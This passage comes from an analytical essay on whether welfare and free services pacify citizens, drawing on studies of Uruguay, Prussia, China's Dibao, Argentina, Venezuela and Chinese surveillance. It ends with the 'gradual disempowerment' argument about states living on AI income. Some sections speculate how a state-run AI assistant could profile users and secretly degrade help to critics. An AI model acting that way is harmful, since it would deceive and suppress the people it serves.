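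The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the payments. In both Bahrain and Kuwait, people protested despite the money, and their main complaint was about how their rulers governed. Bahrain's protesters came mostly from a Shia majority with long-standing grievances against a Sunni monarchy, which the payments did not address. Kuwait's were angry about corruption, and a payment from the same government did not fix it.

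### Why withdrawal may matter more than provision

Political scientists have long suspected that a government loses more support by taking a benefit away than it gained by granting it. The usual explanation is that people come to treat a gain as normal, while a loss is sudden and the people affected know exactly what they had. Politicians therefore try to claim credit for expansions and hide their responsibility for cuts.

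However, this asymmetry is hard to find in elections. According to *Welfare by design* (Marinova and Hellwig, 2026), the evidence that voters punish welfare cuts is mixed at best. The paper cites a recent assessment that found no electoral consequences. Ponticelli and Voth also cite research that found governments typically lost no votes after austerity programmes.

Marinova and Hellwig think that measures of total generosity conceal how reforms affect support for governments, because one reform often helps some people and hurts others. In the 1990s, Sweden reduced pension entitlements for white-collar employees while adding credits for people whose careers had been interrupted by raising children or unemployment. The two changes may cancel out in a measure of total generosity. Using government approval ratings from eleven European countries between 1986 and 2019, Marinova and Hellwig found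 that governments lost more support for cutting needs-based pensions when economic insecurity was high.

That explanation is sensible, but it also gives researchers more places to look for an effect. A simpler one is that elections measure support among all voters, while protests involve only the people who join them. A hundred thousand angry pensioners can fill the centre of a capital and still be a small fraction of the electorate. If so, withdrawing an AI service would be most dangerous for a government when the users who lost it were well organised and had no substitute, even if most voters barely noticed.

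### Gratitude at the polls

The clearest evidence that cash can win support comes from Uruguay. A left-wing government took office there in 2005 and created PANES, a temporary programme that mainly gave very poor households a monthly payment. Officials scored applicants on household characteristics and paid those on the poorer side of a cut-off. Households just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise nearly identical, so any difference in their politics probably came from the programme.

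In *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011), Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito found that recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the current government over the previous one, and that the difference persisted after the payments ended. The effect on recipients was large, but they made up only about a tenth of households, so a 12-point rise among them would increase national support by a little over one point.

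Two big Mexican programmes seem not to have increased support for the incumbents. *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?* (Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera, 2020) examined Seguro Popular, a public health insurance scheme, through a very large randomised experiment. It also re-examined Progresa, the cash programme for poor mothers. An earlier analysis of Progresa's randomised introduction had found that it raised turnout and the governing party's vote. Imai and colleagues corrected the data, improved the methods and found no effect of either programme on support for the incumbents.

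The null result from the Progresa experiment is less striking because villages in both groups had joined the programme by the 2000 election, one group about 21 months before the vote and the other about six. The comparison therefore measures how an additional year or so of payments affected support for the governing party. If the first few payments were enough to make recipients grateful, both groups would have been equally grateful.

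The Uruguayan result has its own weakness because it relies on what people told an interviewer. Poor households might tell a stranger that they like the government that pays them and then vote as they always have. But politeness is unlikely to explain the whole gap in stated support, because the gap lasted after the programme ended.

Voters may also give credit only when they can tell who deserves it. Uruguayans closely associated PANES with one new government. In Mexico, all the major parties had backed the two programmes, and fixed rules gave politicians little say over who benefited. AI services could make it even harder to tell who deserves credit. If a state offers a free assistant that runs on a famous company's model, users may credit the company rather than the government.

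### Benefits that strengthened the recipients

A policy can change later politics by changing the resources, interests and organisation of the people it affects. Political scientists call this *policy feedback*. It can work in the provider's favour, but in two well-known cases it did not.

Otto von Bismarck, Germany's chancellor, openly hoped that social insurance would "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed". His government had banned most socialist activity in 1878, though socialists could still run for parliament as individuals. In 1883 it introduced compulsory health insurance for industrial workers, which covered doctors, medicine and up to 13 weeks of sick pay.

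*Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (Kersting 2025) found that Bismarck's insurance reform increased the socialist vote. About 35% of blue-collar workers already had insurance through their mine, factory or trade, so the law brought much more new coverage to some constituencies than to others. Kersting compared 229 Prussian constituencies over seven elections between 1874 and 1890, allowing for the share of blue-collar workers in each. The socialist vote had followed similar trends in these constituencies before the reform. Afterwards, each additional percentage point of the local population that gained insurance added about 0.8 percentage points to the socialist vote, when the party averaged less than 6%. Bismarck's coalition seems to have lost votes in the same places, though that estimate is less certain.

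The socialists were already gaining at the 1884 election, before the insurance had started, so better health or higher incomes can't explain their gains. Kersting attributes them to voters seeing social reform as the socialists' cause. Bismarck conceded in parliament that the reforms existed because of fear of social democracy, and the socialists quoted him in their campaigns.

The law also gave the socialists something to organise and a lawful reason to meet, while the government was trying to suppress their party. Workers could join mutual funds that they ran themselves, and the party held more than 1,000 events to recruit members. About 800,000 workers had joined by 1885, nearly a fifth of everyone insured, even though employers contributed nothing to these funds.

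Kersting's method compares places with one another, so it can't show how the socialists would have done nationally without the reform. It also provides little evidence about workers who already had insurance. The extra votes brought few extra seats.

Bismarck may still have got part of what he wanted. The socialist party became more moderate after the reform, and its members of parliament became more willing to compromise. Some historians credit social insurance with reconciling workers to the German state. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Germany's elite offered welfare instead of power to prevent revolution. That account is compatible with a socialist party that wins votes and bargains in parliament, so whether the policy worked depends on whether the ruler was more afraid of an uprising or of losing votes.

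Andrea Louise Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American public pension, turned older Americans into one of the country's most politically active groups. In the 1950s many of them were poor, and they took less part in politics than younger adults. As the programme grew, it gave them more money, free time in retirement, and a shared interest that parties and pressure groups could appeal to. Richer Americans are usually more active in politics, but poorer retirees, who depended more on Social Security, were more likely than richer ones to take political action over it.

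In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed steep benefit cuts for people who retired early. After a public outcry, the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the idea.

Older Americans also became healthier and better educated over these decades, which would have made them more politically active even without the programme. The reversal among poorer retirees is harder to explain by health and education, so it is better evidence for Campbell's argument. The retirees she studied were neither passive nor reliably grateful to the party that had created the programme. Users of an AI assistant might be slower to form a political group, since each deals with the service alone and many would have nothing else in common.

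### Why money may not replace lost status

Many workers whose jobs are at risk from new technology have moved towards right-wing populist parties, which often don't support larger transfers. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, cites the political scientists Jane Gingrich and Thomas Kurer for the finding that benefits have done little to prevent this. This is puzzling if lost income is the workers' main grievance, because they should then favour parties that promise redistribution, and generous welfare should calm them.

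Existing welfare states usually replace only part of a lost wage, so the finding doesn't show how people would respond to payments that replaced all of it. But it is evidence against the assumption that people stop objecting to economic change once the state has compensated them.

Loss of status is one possible explanation. A job gives a worker, such as a skilled machinist or senior clerk, a social rank that she and her neighbours recognise. When technology makes her skill less valuable, she loses rank even if she keeps her job and a transfer makes up her lost income. The transfer can't restore her rank, because nobody admires her for receiving it. She may then turn to politicians who promise to bring back the old order, and feel hostile towards the groups and institutions she blames for its loss. On this account, a provider could keep raising the payment without reducing her grievance.

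Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India about what they get from work. A third valued their job mainly for its purpose or interest, 23% for the company of others, 17% for status and 26% for the money. Most would leave their job if guaranteed their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if guaranteed 120% of it to leave.

The answers about status complicate the theory. Workers who cared most about status asked for the least to give up their jobs, a median of 60% of their pay, compared with 70% for those who worked mainly for money and 80% for those who worked for purpose. Most of the status-driven workers said they would look for another job or start a business. They seem to have assumed there would be other ways to gain status, which would be a poor assumption if AI were doing most of the work.

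Money-minded workers were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects and the most eager to dismantle existing institutions. But when people expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, political pessimism and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose more steeply in the other groups than among money-minded workers. These are correlations between answers to hypothetical questions, so they may only show that pessimistic people give pessimistic answers throughout. Google DeepMind, which employs Jacobs and sells AI, also supported the survey. Still, the results suggest that guaranteed incomes would satisfy many people but leave a substantial minority with a complaint that money doesn't address.

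### Protest, support and defence of the programme

People who argue about whether benefits pacify often confuse three outcomes: recipients protesting less, supporting the provider more, and defending the programme. These don't always occur together. A pensioner might stay away from demonstrations for years because she lives comfortably, vote for the opposition throughout, and still march as soon as the government tries to cut her pension.

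The evidence is strongest that recipients will defend a programme they benefit from. Ponticelli and Voth found that deep spending cuts provoked unrest across two dozen countries. In Egypt, food riots forced Sadat to reverse subsidy cuts within days, while American retirees protected Social Security through ordinary politics. Most of this evidence comes from democracies, and it concerns organised or sudden opposition more than how people vote in national elections.

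The evidence that benefits reduce protest is thinner. The two Indian studies support the claim, but they are mainly about violence, and the effect depended on patience in one and on competent local officials in the other. The findings on support for the provider are the least consistent. Support rose in Uruguay, did not detectably change in Mexico and fell in Prussia. Dictatorships with pensions survive longer, but this could be due to any of these three effects or to the loyalty of a few important groups.

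A programme can therefore become hard to remove without making its provider any safer. A ruler who had given everyone a free AI service would find it risky to take back, but citizens who fought to keep it might be just as happy to receive it from the next government. How hard they fought would depend on the alternatives. Egyptians in 1977 had no other source of cheap food, while many users of a state assistant could switch to a commercial one within hours.

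## How selective benefits control the people who receive them

Bismarck's insurance and American Social Security followed fixed rules, which left officials little room to favour or punish individuals. Officials have a different kind of control over people when they decide case by case who gets help. A closely studied example is China's Minimum Livelihood Guarantee, or Dibao, which paid cash to about 19 million people in cities and 52 million in the countryside in 2014. Its written rules concern poverty, but *Buying Inertia* (Pan 2015) argues that officials in some urban neighbourhoods also use it to keep potential troublemakers quiet.

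### Who gets Dibao

Each city sets an income line, and the state pays poorer households enough to reach it. The payments are small. At the end of 2011 the line averaged 376 yuan a month in 36 large cities, and in most of them it was below what an average household spent on food. Much of the programme's appeal comes from extra benefits such as cheap housing, fuel subsidies and help with school costs. Local governments can hand these out at any time, often in limited numbers.

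The residents' committee largely determines whether an application succeeds. District officials usually give the final approval, but the committee assesses the family's income, which is hard to do when people work informally. These committees run urban neighbourhoods of a few thousand households and are formally outside the state, but many of their members also belong to the local Communist Party branch.

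Pan describes how a committee could reach opposite decisions about the same family while keeping to the rules. It could turn the family down by treating a television as evidence of hidden earnings, or by counting help from relatives as income. Or it could help them qualify by advising them to move the television, ask the relatives to stop helping during the review, and average out their uneven earnings. A committee may also have many qualified families to choose from, since only 20% to 30% of entitled households received the benefit, according to a 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences cited in Leng's *How China's 'dibao' social safety net is being used to silence dissent*.

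Pan compares two families who lived ten minutes' walk apart in Qingdao. Mrs Wang and her husband sold mops and kitchenware on the street. When he was injured and she asked about Dibao, her committee told her not to apply, saying she could find another job or ask relatives for money. Mr Li was in his forties, healthy and out of work. He had recently left prison and was threatening to protest outside government offices about an injury he had suffered in prison. His committee offered to help him get Dibao to "stabilize his mental state".

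### How help becomes supervision

Mr Li's committee learned of his threats from its block captains, mostly older women who pass on news about their neighbours. The committee's director and a police officer visited him repeatedly before the committee arranged his payments. In her later book, *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), Pan calls this kind of help *repressive assistance*. According to the chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance*, the benefit gives officials more contact with the people they want to control, which makes surveillance easier and makes recipients feel obliged to the officials and dependent on them.

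A welfare visit is useful for monitoring people because it has an innocent purpose. An official who calls to check a household's income can also find out who has been staying there and whether anyone plans to travel to Beijing with a complaint. Recipients also risk losing the benefit, so Dibao, China's minimum income guarantee, can in practice be conditional on not protesting, even though no rule mentions protest.

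Officials had always hoped that the Dibao programme would keep the poor calm by relieving poverty. Vortherms (2022), reviewing *Welfare for Autocrats* in *The China Journal*, recounts Pan's argument that this changed after the 1999 demonstrations by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the government then banned. The Party's concern with social control spread into policies that had little to do with security, and officials began to aim Dibao at particular people.

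### Three tests of who gets help

Pan's dissertation tests the argument in three ways, first by looking at when cities give out extra benefits. Cities hold annual meetings of their people's congress and political consultative conference, and officials expect people with grievances to raise them then. Pan gathered news reports of 2,390 extra benefits for Dibao households in 36 large cities between January 2008 and June 2013. Cities were 38% more likely to give out these benefits before or during the meetings than afterwards. Many meetings fall close to Chinese New Year, when gifts are customary, but the figure was 52% for meetings at least 20 days from the holiday.

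Cities with more ethnic minority groups, where officials expect more trouble, also gave out more extra benefits. This held after Pan controlled for poverty, city revenue, the share of elderly people and the number of reported protests. Both patterns suggest that officials were trying to prevent protest rather than pay people who had already protested. But city leaders may also want good news to announce around their annual meeting, which would produce the same timing.

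Pan's experiment with county governments is stronger evidence because she assigned the messages at random. She posted requests for help on their public web forums in the name of an unemployed man with a sick mother and a son at school, who said his residents' committee had refused him Dibao. In half the requests he added that people around him had the same problem, and if the government couldn't help, they would try to work out what they could do together.

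Of the 519 counties that received the plain request, 32% replied, compared with 42% of the 525 that received the hint of collective action. The share replying in public rose from 21% to 32%. Officials also gave fuller answers. The share of counties that explained how to apply rose from 13% to 19%, counting those without a working forum as not replying.

Even a vague threat therefore got more attention. However, officials also learned from the added sentences that several families had the same problem, and some may have replied because the answer would be useful to more people. Since the applicant was fictitious, the experiment measured replies, not payments.

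In 2013, Pan's team visited 100 neighbourhoods in four cities to survey who received Dibao, and 97 took part. Nearly all had block captains, but the captains were well known to residents in only about a third. Pan treated this familiarity as a sign that captains could pick up private information. She estimated that a neighbourhood with well-known captains had a 43% chance of having former prisoners among its Dibao recipients, compared with 14% elsewhere, and an 80% chance of having disabled recipients, compared with 97% elsewhere.

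This is the weakest of the three tests. Only 12 neighbourhoods reported any former prisoners on Dibao, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 to 48 percentage points. Pan had no figures for how many former prisoners lived in each neighbourhood. Most committees that named a crime said it was drug use, and some cities guarantee Dibao to prisoners on their release, which could be ordinary rehabilitation. *Buying time*, China Books Review's review of the book, quotes Pan's answer that anyone who reads it this way accepts the regime's own idea of crime, which includes political dissent and religious practice.

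### Whether the recipients stayed quiet

The tests show that officials favour people they fear, but not whether the favours worked. *Repressing with Social Assistance*, which draws on a national survey and news of Dibao payments, reports that the programme may not reduce protest on average among the people it targets. The programme does deter specific activities when officials manage and monitor a person closely.

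It's hard to tell how much the money adds in those cases. A man who gets weekly visits from the police might stay at home even without a payment. *Welfare for Autocrats*, an article in *Bitter Winter*, a magazine that campaigns for religious freedom, quotes Pan on two Falun Gong members who received Dibao under supervision after their release. They "expressed high levels of fear" and wanted to avoid the government's attention. That sounds more like targeted repression than gratitude, and in the protest model it would mean most of the effect came from the expected punishment, *c*.

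Giving benefits to some people also annoys others. In neighbourhoods where former prisoners received Dibao, Pan estimated a 55% chance that the committee would name residents' complaints as a main difficulty, compared with 20% elsewhere. Residents asked why the state was rewarding criminals while ordinary families got nothing. In Qingdao, committee members and block captains visited one disappointed man up to three times a day for a week. In Zhengzhou, several residents blocked the entrance to their committee's office and threatened its members' families.

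Such incidents may have been exceptional, since residents in both kinds of neighbourhood were about equally satisfied with the programme overall. But China Books Review reports that areas which used Dibao for security scored lower on measures of local government legitimacy and had more protests about welfare. Vortherms describes Pan's concern that the programme could create more discontent among the people it passes over than it prevents among those it targets.

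Paying people who threaten trouble can also encourage them to threaten more. Pan describes a county in Jiangxi province that gave Dibao worth 100 yuan a month to veterans who had petitioned as a group in 2006. They petitioned again the next year, and the county doubled the payment and promised annual rises of 15%. In 2010 thousands of veterans protested in the provincial capital. Pan thinks this is why officials prefer to act before a protest and to hide their reasons. If neighbours realise that threats bring money, more of them will make threats.

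The number of Dibao recipients fell from 75.8 million in 2011 to 40.3 million in 2022, even though the central government kept calling for wider coverage, according to *Central Local Relations, Accountability and Defensive Administration*. A broad pension programme could hardly shrink this much without many people noticing, but officials can still use a shrinking Dibao to control the people who remain on it.

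### Votes for food in Argentina

Parties in democracies have more trouble monitoring recipients than Chinese officials do, because protests are visible and votes are supposed to be secret. A voter can take a party's food parcel and then vote for somebody else. *Perverse Accountability* (Stokes 2005) argues that Argentine parties gave out parcels anyway because party workers lived among the voters and could often guess how they had voted. Parties also printed their own ballot papers. One organiser described handing people a ballot in the taxi to the polling station, so that they had little chance to swap it.

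Guesses about how someone voted don't have to be very accurate if the exchange continues over several elections. Suppose a parcel is worth 20 to a voter at each election, and she counts voting against her preference as a loss of 8. She gains 12 each time she keeps to the bargain. If she cheats, she avoids the loss of 8 now, but if caught she loses her place on the list for the next four elections, and with it a total gain of 48. Keeping to the bargain is then worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is more than one in six.

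A recipient's vote depends on how likely she thinks the party is to find out about it. In a 2003 survey of 2,000 people in four Argentine provinces, Stokes found that 37% thought party workers could find out how a person in their neighbourhood had voted, while 51% thought they could not. Earlier surveys by Brusco, Nazareno and Stokes suggest that vote buying works on poorer people when parties can monitor them.

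Stokes's theory also predicts who gets the parcels. One party worker had about 40 voters to mobilise and only ten bags of food. Committed supporters would vote for the party without a bag, and committed opponents would not change their vote for one, so the party does best by giving bags to people who are undecided or mildly opposed. Dibao committees seem to make a similar calculation when they give benefits to a man who might protest rather than to a quiet neighbour who is just as poor.

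### Venezuela's list of opponents

In Venezuela, government officials could look up who had signed a petition to remove President Hugo Chávez. Opposition groups organised three petitions for a recall vote between late 2002 and the end of 2003. The third led to a vote in August 2004, which Chávez won. A computer program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters, then spread through government offices. Anyone who typed in a voter's identity number could see the voter's name, birth date and address, whether they had signed the third petition, and whether they took part in several of the government's social programmes.

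Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, matched the petition lists to national household surveys. Before 2005, the gaps in pay and employment between signers and other voters had been fairly stable. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5% relative to non-signers', and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. In the version they published in 2011, the fall in employment is 1.3 points. Signers also became less likely to work in the public sector and more likely to have informal jobs.

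Non-signers in the industries where opposition supporters worked did not suffer a matching fall in pay, which suggests that a general decline in those industries did not cause the signers' losses. Earnings fell by roughly 9% among people who had signed the third petition, but people who had signed only the earlier ones had no detectable loss. The Maisanta software listed only the third petition's signers, so this difference suggests that its use caused the losses.

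The study measured jobs and wages, so it does not show whether signers also lost social benefits. It is poor evidence that threats prevent opposition. In October 2003 Chávez warned on national television that signers' names would be recorded. Weeks later nearly 3.5 million people signed, compared with 2.8 million in the previous drive. When the electoral council questioned 1.2 million of the signatures, more than half of those voters returned to confirm them. The warnings may have kept other people from signing, and the later punishments may have discouraged further opposition, but the study tested neither.

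### What an AI-run service would change

All these systems relied on people or ordinary databases. The table separates what officials or parties have already done without AI, what an AI service could technically do, and what remains conjecture.

| Change | Observed without AI | Technically available with AI | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identity across services | Maisanta joined identity numbers, signatures and programme records | One login for an assistant, benefits and appointments | Officials use the login to find and punish critics |
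| Inference of political leanings | Block captains and party workers judged their neighbours | Software sorts users by what they write and ask | The result affects the service each user gets |
| Personal adjustment of benefits | Dibao committees chose among poor households | Different limits, offers or answers for each account | The operator adjusts them to each user's likelihood of protest |
| Hidden delay or degradation | Counties gave fuller answers to applicants who hinted at protest | Slower replies or a weaker model for chosen accounts | The operator does this to critics |
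| Fewer officials who might refuse | Some Dibao committees knew little and did the minimum | Software decides without a caseworker | Political orders meet less resistance |

With a shared identity, a government would not need to compile a list like Maisanta, which depended on voters openly signing a petition. An assistant's operator would have a record of what each user had asked, even if the user had never taken a public position. Pan speculated in 2015 that cheap personal data might make selective welfare much easier, because collecting private information had been the difficult part.

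Block captains learn things because their neighbours trust them, and they lose that trust if they are known to report everything. An AI assistant could have the same problem. People may tell it about their debts, illnesses and anger at a local official, but they would probably become more careful once they suspected it was passing this on.

Predicting who might protest would also produce many errors. Suppose a service has 10 million users and 1% of them would join a protest. A classifier that flags 90% of these people and 5% of everyone else would flag 90,000 would-be protesters and 495,000 other users. About five in six of the flagged users would not have protested, and giving them a worse service would annoy many of them.

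Even accurate inference can weaken deterrence if the operator punishes opinions instead of actions. In the protest model, *q* deters only to the extent that protesting makes losing the benefit more likely. If a critic already has a 90% chance of losing her service because of her views, and protesting raises that to 95%, protesting adds only 5 points to her risk. With the earlier numbers, the benefit needed to keep her at home would be 240, compared with about 55 when protesting raises the risk by 90 points. To deter her, a government would have to let her keep the service as long as she stayed at home.

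Adjusting the service for each user could make threats more believable because the operator would not have to cut anyone off completely. Stopping a poor family's payments is drastic and neighbours may notice, whereas reducing a user's daily limit for a week is a small step that the operator can repeat or reverse. The operator can also degrade only some kinds of help. For example, an assistant might still help a claimant with recipes and homework but not mention her right to appeal.

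Automation might remove the protection people get from unwilling or idle officials. Pan found committees that started at ten, took a two-hour lunch and closed at four. They knew little about their residents and could not have identified a future protester. A central system would not depend on their effort. Still, officials are not a reliable safeguard, since the Venezuelan results suggest that many managers went along with the use of the list. Software can also leave records that an engineer could leak or a court could demand, and it might be worse than a patient committee member at calming someone whose application has just been rejected.

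### Conditions that people don't know about

A completely secret condition can't deter anyone through fear, because deterrence depends on what people believe. If a woman has no idea that she could lose a service by protesting, the risk doesn't affect her decision, even if the operator would certainly cut her off. In the protest model her *q* is zero, so the benefit needed to keep her at home is 300, the same as for a universal benefit.

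Suspicion of being monitored may be enough, however. Many Argentines believed that parties could find out how they voted despite the secret ballot, even though they didn't know how parties would do this. A few stories about accounts slowing down after their owners joined a march could have a similar effect on users of a state assistant, whether or not the stories were true. The operator would lose goodwill, because users who suspected political interference might blame it for ordinary faults too.

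Whether a provider wants secrecy depends on whether it is punishing people or rewarding them. Chávez and his supporters publicised the petition lists, and a billboard in Caracas carried the message that people's votes were secret but their signatures were not. A Dibao committee that rewards a possible protester has reason to hide the bargain from his neighbours, who might copy him, but doesn't need to hide it from him. Mr Li almost certainly saw the connection, since the police had questioned him about his threats just before the committee arranged his payments.

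Secretly degrading a service could still obstruct people without frightening them. An assistant might give an organiser vague answers about how to register a march, or be slow to translate her leaflet, and she might give up without learning that her service had been degraded. This would work best on someone acting alone with no other assistant to use. People who organise together are more likely to notice, because they can ask the same question from several accounts and compare the answers.

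## Whether AI would remove the need to pay citizens at all

A ruler has reason to buy citizens' acquiescence only if he needs it. If software could identify the few people who would organise a revolt, the police could stop them and the ruler would no longer have to reward everyone else. And if machines did most of the work, a government could live on the income from them and lose its financial reason to keep people healthy and educated. Neglect would then be a greater danger to citizens than being pacified with good services.

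### Finding opponents instead of paying everyone

A dictator who can't tell whether citizens are loyal or just afraid doesn't know whom to arrest. Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that this ignorance makes broad benefits worth their cost.

In Xu's theory, a protest needs radicals to organise it and moderates to join it. Radicals are more expensive to buy off than moderates, and they may take the money and protest anyway. A dictator who can't tell the two groups apart gives benefits to everybody, so moderates stay at home and radicals have nobody to lead. Once he can identify the radicals through surveillance, he can have them watched or jailed and spend less on everyone else.

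Suppose a county has 500,000 residents, 500 of whom would organise a protest. A benefit that keeps the moderates at home costs 20 per resident, or 10 million in total, while watching or jailing a suspect costs 2,000. If the police knew the organisers' names, they could watch or jail all 500 for 1 million. If only one suspect in 20 is an organiser, they have to pursue 10,000 people to reach all 500, which costs 20 million. With these numbers, repression is cheaper than the benefit only if more than one suspect in ten is an organiser.

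AI could also make the benefit cheaper. If it reduced the cost from 20 per resident to 2, the ruler could keep the whole county content for 1 million, and he would save nothing by knowing exactly who the organisers were. But an AI assistant is more likely to become that cheap than the pensions, medical insurance and farm spending that Xu's theory concerns.

The theory covers stable dictatorships that don't depend on oil or similar income. A regime near collapse may use violence against whole crowds, and one with a large unearned income has more money to reward its supporters.

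### What China's Golden Shield changed

China's Ministry of Public Security proposed a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield, in 1998. Its first phase gave local police a database of residents, connected to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. A local official told Xu how police used it against petitioners, who travel to higher authorities with complaints. If someone on the watchlist bought a ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them from travelling.

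Xu compared places that finished the system earlier with those that finished later. The ministry commended about 40 prefectures for completing the first phase, and Xu treated the other 280 or so as having finished after 2005. Using records from roughly 2,860 counties between 1994 and 2007, Xu found that spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose faster where the system was complete.

The estimated increase is 11.6% when the model removes fixed differences between counties, and 3.6% when it instead accounts for each county's spending the year before. Xu treats these as upper and lower bounds. The estimate is 6.9% with a third method, which gives more weight to counties with similar earlier trends. The figures exclude most of the cost of the Golden Shield itself, which the central government paid.

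The data cover only the two years after the system was completed. Police forces that won commendations may also have been more ambitious than others and might have increased their budgets anyway, though the third method reduces this concern.

The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared these with other counties using a list of political prisoners kept by a commission of the US Congress. Counties with cameras detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, or roughly one more for every ten counties. This increase is large relative to the average of 0.13 but small in absolute numbers. The increase remained after Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

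By 2017 the two groups of counties had similar numbers again. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to avoid surveillance, but the data can't show which.

The theory also predicts that benefits will suffer. In counties that had completed the first phase, annual security spending rose by about 29 million yuan relative to other counties, while welfare spending fell behind by about 31 million and farm spending by about 10 million. Welfare spending still grew, only more slowly, so these were not absolute cuts. The combined shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so counties did not simply move money from one budget to the other.

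The results for the cameras are less consistent. The number of hospital beds grew 2.4% less in counties with cameras, but the number of welfare centres didn't detectably change. Xu also used grain, cotton and oil crop harvests as a very indirect measure of farm spending.

Xu's welfare figure also combines pensions and insurance with subsistence payments such as Dibao, which neighbourhood committees can direct at people they fear. The figure might therefore have grown more slowly partly because officials were choosing recipients more carefully. Xu acknowledges that surveillance may have helped governments target benefits at individuals. If so, surveillance and selective benefits would work together, as they did when police visits preceded Mr Li's payments in Qingdao.

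Neither phase had a detectable effect on education spending or the number of pupils. One explanation is that a county that no longer has to placate its residents still needs workers who can read. This explanation is tentative, because Chinese counties have to fund compulsory schooling whatever their officials want. If it is right, surveillance weakens the political reason to spend money on people but not the economic one.

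### Whether facial recognition reduces protest

A rise in arrests doesn't prove that surveillance reduces unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested for this effect more directly by matching news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial-recognition technology.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely figures vary), local police purchases of the technology rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the technology, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

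Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison between places would make it look useless. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or rain affect whether people elsewhere protest that day too. The researchers tested whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition.

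An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of facial recognition technology reduced the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and cameras reduced it by more than half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect, so the result probably isn't just a sign of modern, well-run local government.

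There is fairly good evidence that the technology deters some protest, but prefectures did not acquire it at random, and the estimate for facial recognition without cameras is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. People who would stay home from a protest because of a thunderstorm may also be unusually easy to deter with cameras. Beraja and colleagues don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

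They also did not study welfare, so their results don't show that police technology replaced benefits. Xu's study is more direct evidence for that. It finds that some kinds of spending grew more slowly after the introduction of a system much simpler than current AI.

### Oil and the rentier state

Oil-rich states are the closest existing example of governments that don't depend on their citizens' work for revenue. A government that taxes wages needs people to work, report their income and accept being taxed, and taxpayers may demand a say in return. Oil revenue lets a government keep taxes low and still pay for a large police force and jobs for its supporters. Rentier-state theory holds that this makes the government less answerable to its people.

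*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) had earlier found no general tendency for resource wealth to keep countries authoritarian. That study used records going back to 1800 and controlled for lasting differences between countries, such as those between Saudi Arabia and Sweden.

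*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the 1970s but wrong about the period since. Oil-producing and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, countries that produced less than $100 worth of oil per person became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least that much. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold.

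They attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies took most of the oil profits in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments nationalised these companies' assets or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and began collecting the profits themselves.

This explanation is persuasive because it gives a reason to expect the change at the time it happened, and because the result holds for any break year from 1982 to 1990. But those years also brought waves of democratisation in Latin America and eastern Europe, where relatively few countries depended on oil revenue, so part of the difference may be regional.

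Andersen and Ross find the theory most credible when applied to autocratic governments' oil revenue, and they cite the political scientist Kevin Morrison's 2009 work among the research on this. Morrison argues that non-tax revenue in general, including foreign aid, stabilises both democracies and dictatorships. He also argues that dictatorships use some of it for social spending, so on his account it can pay for pacification.

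The history of oil suggests that AI would turn a government into a rentier only if the government received the profits, for example through taxes on AI use. If private companies kept the profits, the government would be more like an oil state of the 1950s. A country that imported all its AI might be even worse off, because it would lose wage taxes as jobs disappeared and have no AI profits to replace that revenue.

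### States that live on AI income

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies the rentier argument to AI. States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they have had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate much of the tax revenue, and the state would gain less from educated and productive citizens.

People would lose other kinds of influence too. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and may do so if a government treats the public badly enough. Automated forces would weaken that restraint. Governments would adopt AI because it was cheaper or because a rival state had adopted it, so none of this requires a plot by politicians or AI systems.

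Some writers call a stronger version of this argument the *intelligence curse*, by analogy with the resource curse. They claim that states and companies care for ordinary people mainly because people earn them money or can threaten their power. Once AI earns the money, these writers expect states and companies to invest in data centres and power stations instead of schools. A government that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens might also fall behind governments that didn't.

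These writers expect AI to be worse for the public than oil. Oil will eventually run out or lose its value, which gives oil states some reason to develop other industries. Oil states also still need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries. AI could do all those jobs and would keep improving.

The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. If people kept even a modest economic role, a government would still gain from their education and health. The argument is also weaker where people have influence that doesn't come from their work. Democratic governments pay pensioners, most of whom no longer work, partly because they vote and organise. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has saved much of the oil income in a public fund. It's harder to know whether voters would keep this influence if almost nobody worked and the government no longer needed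 their cooperation for anything else.

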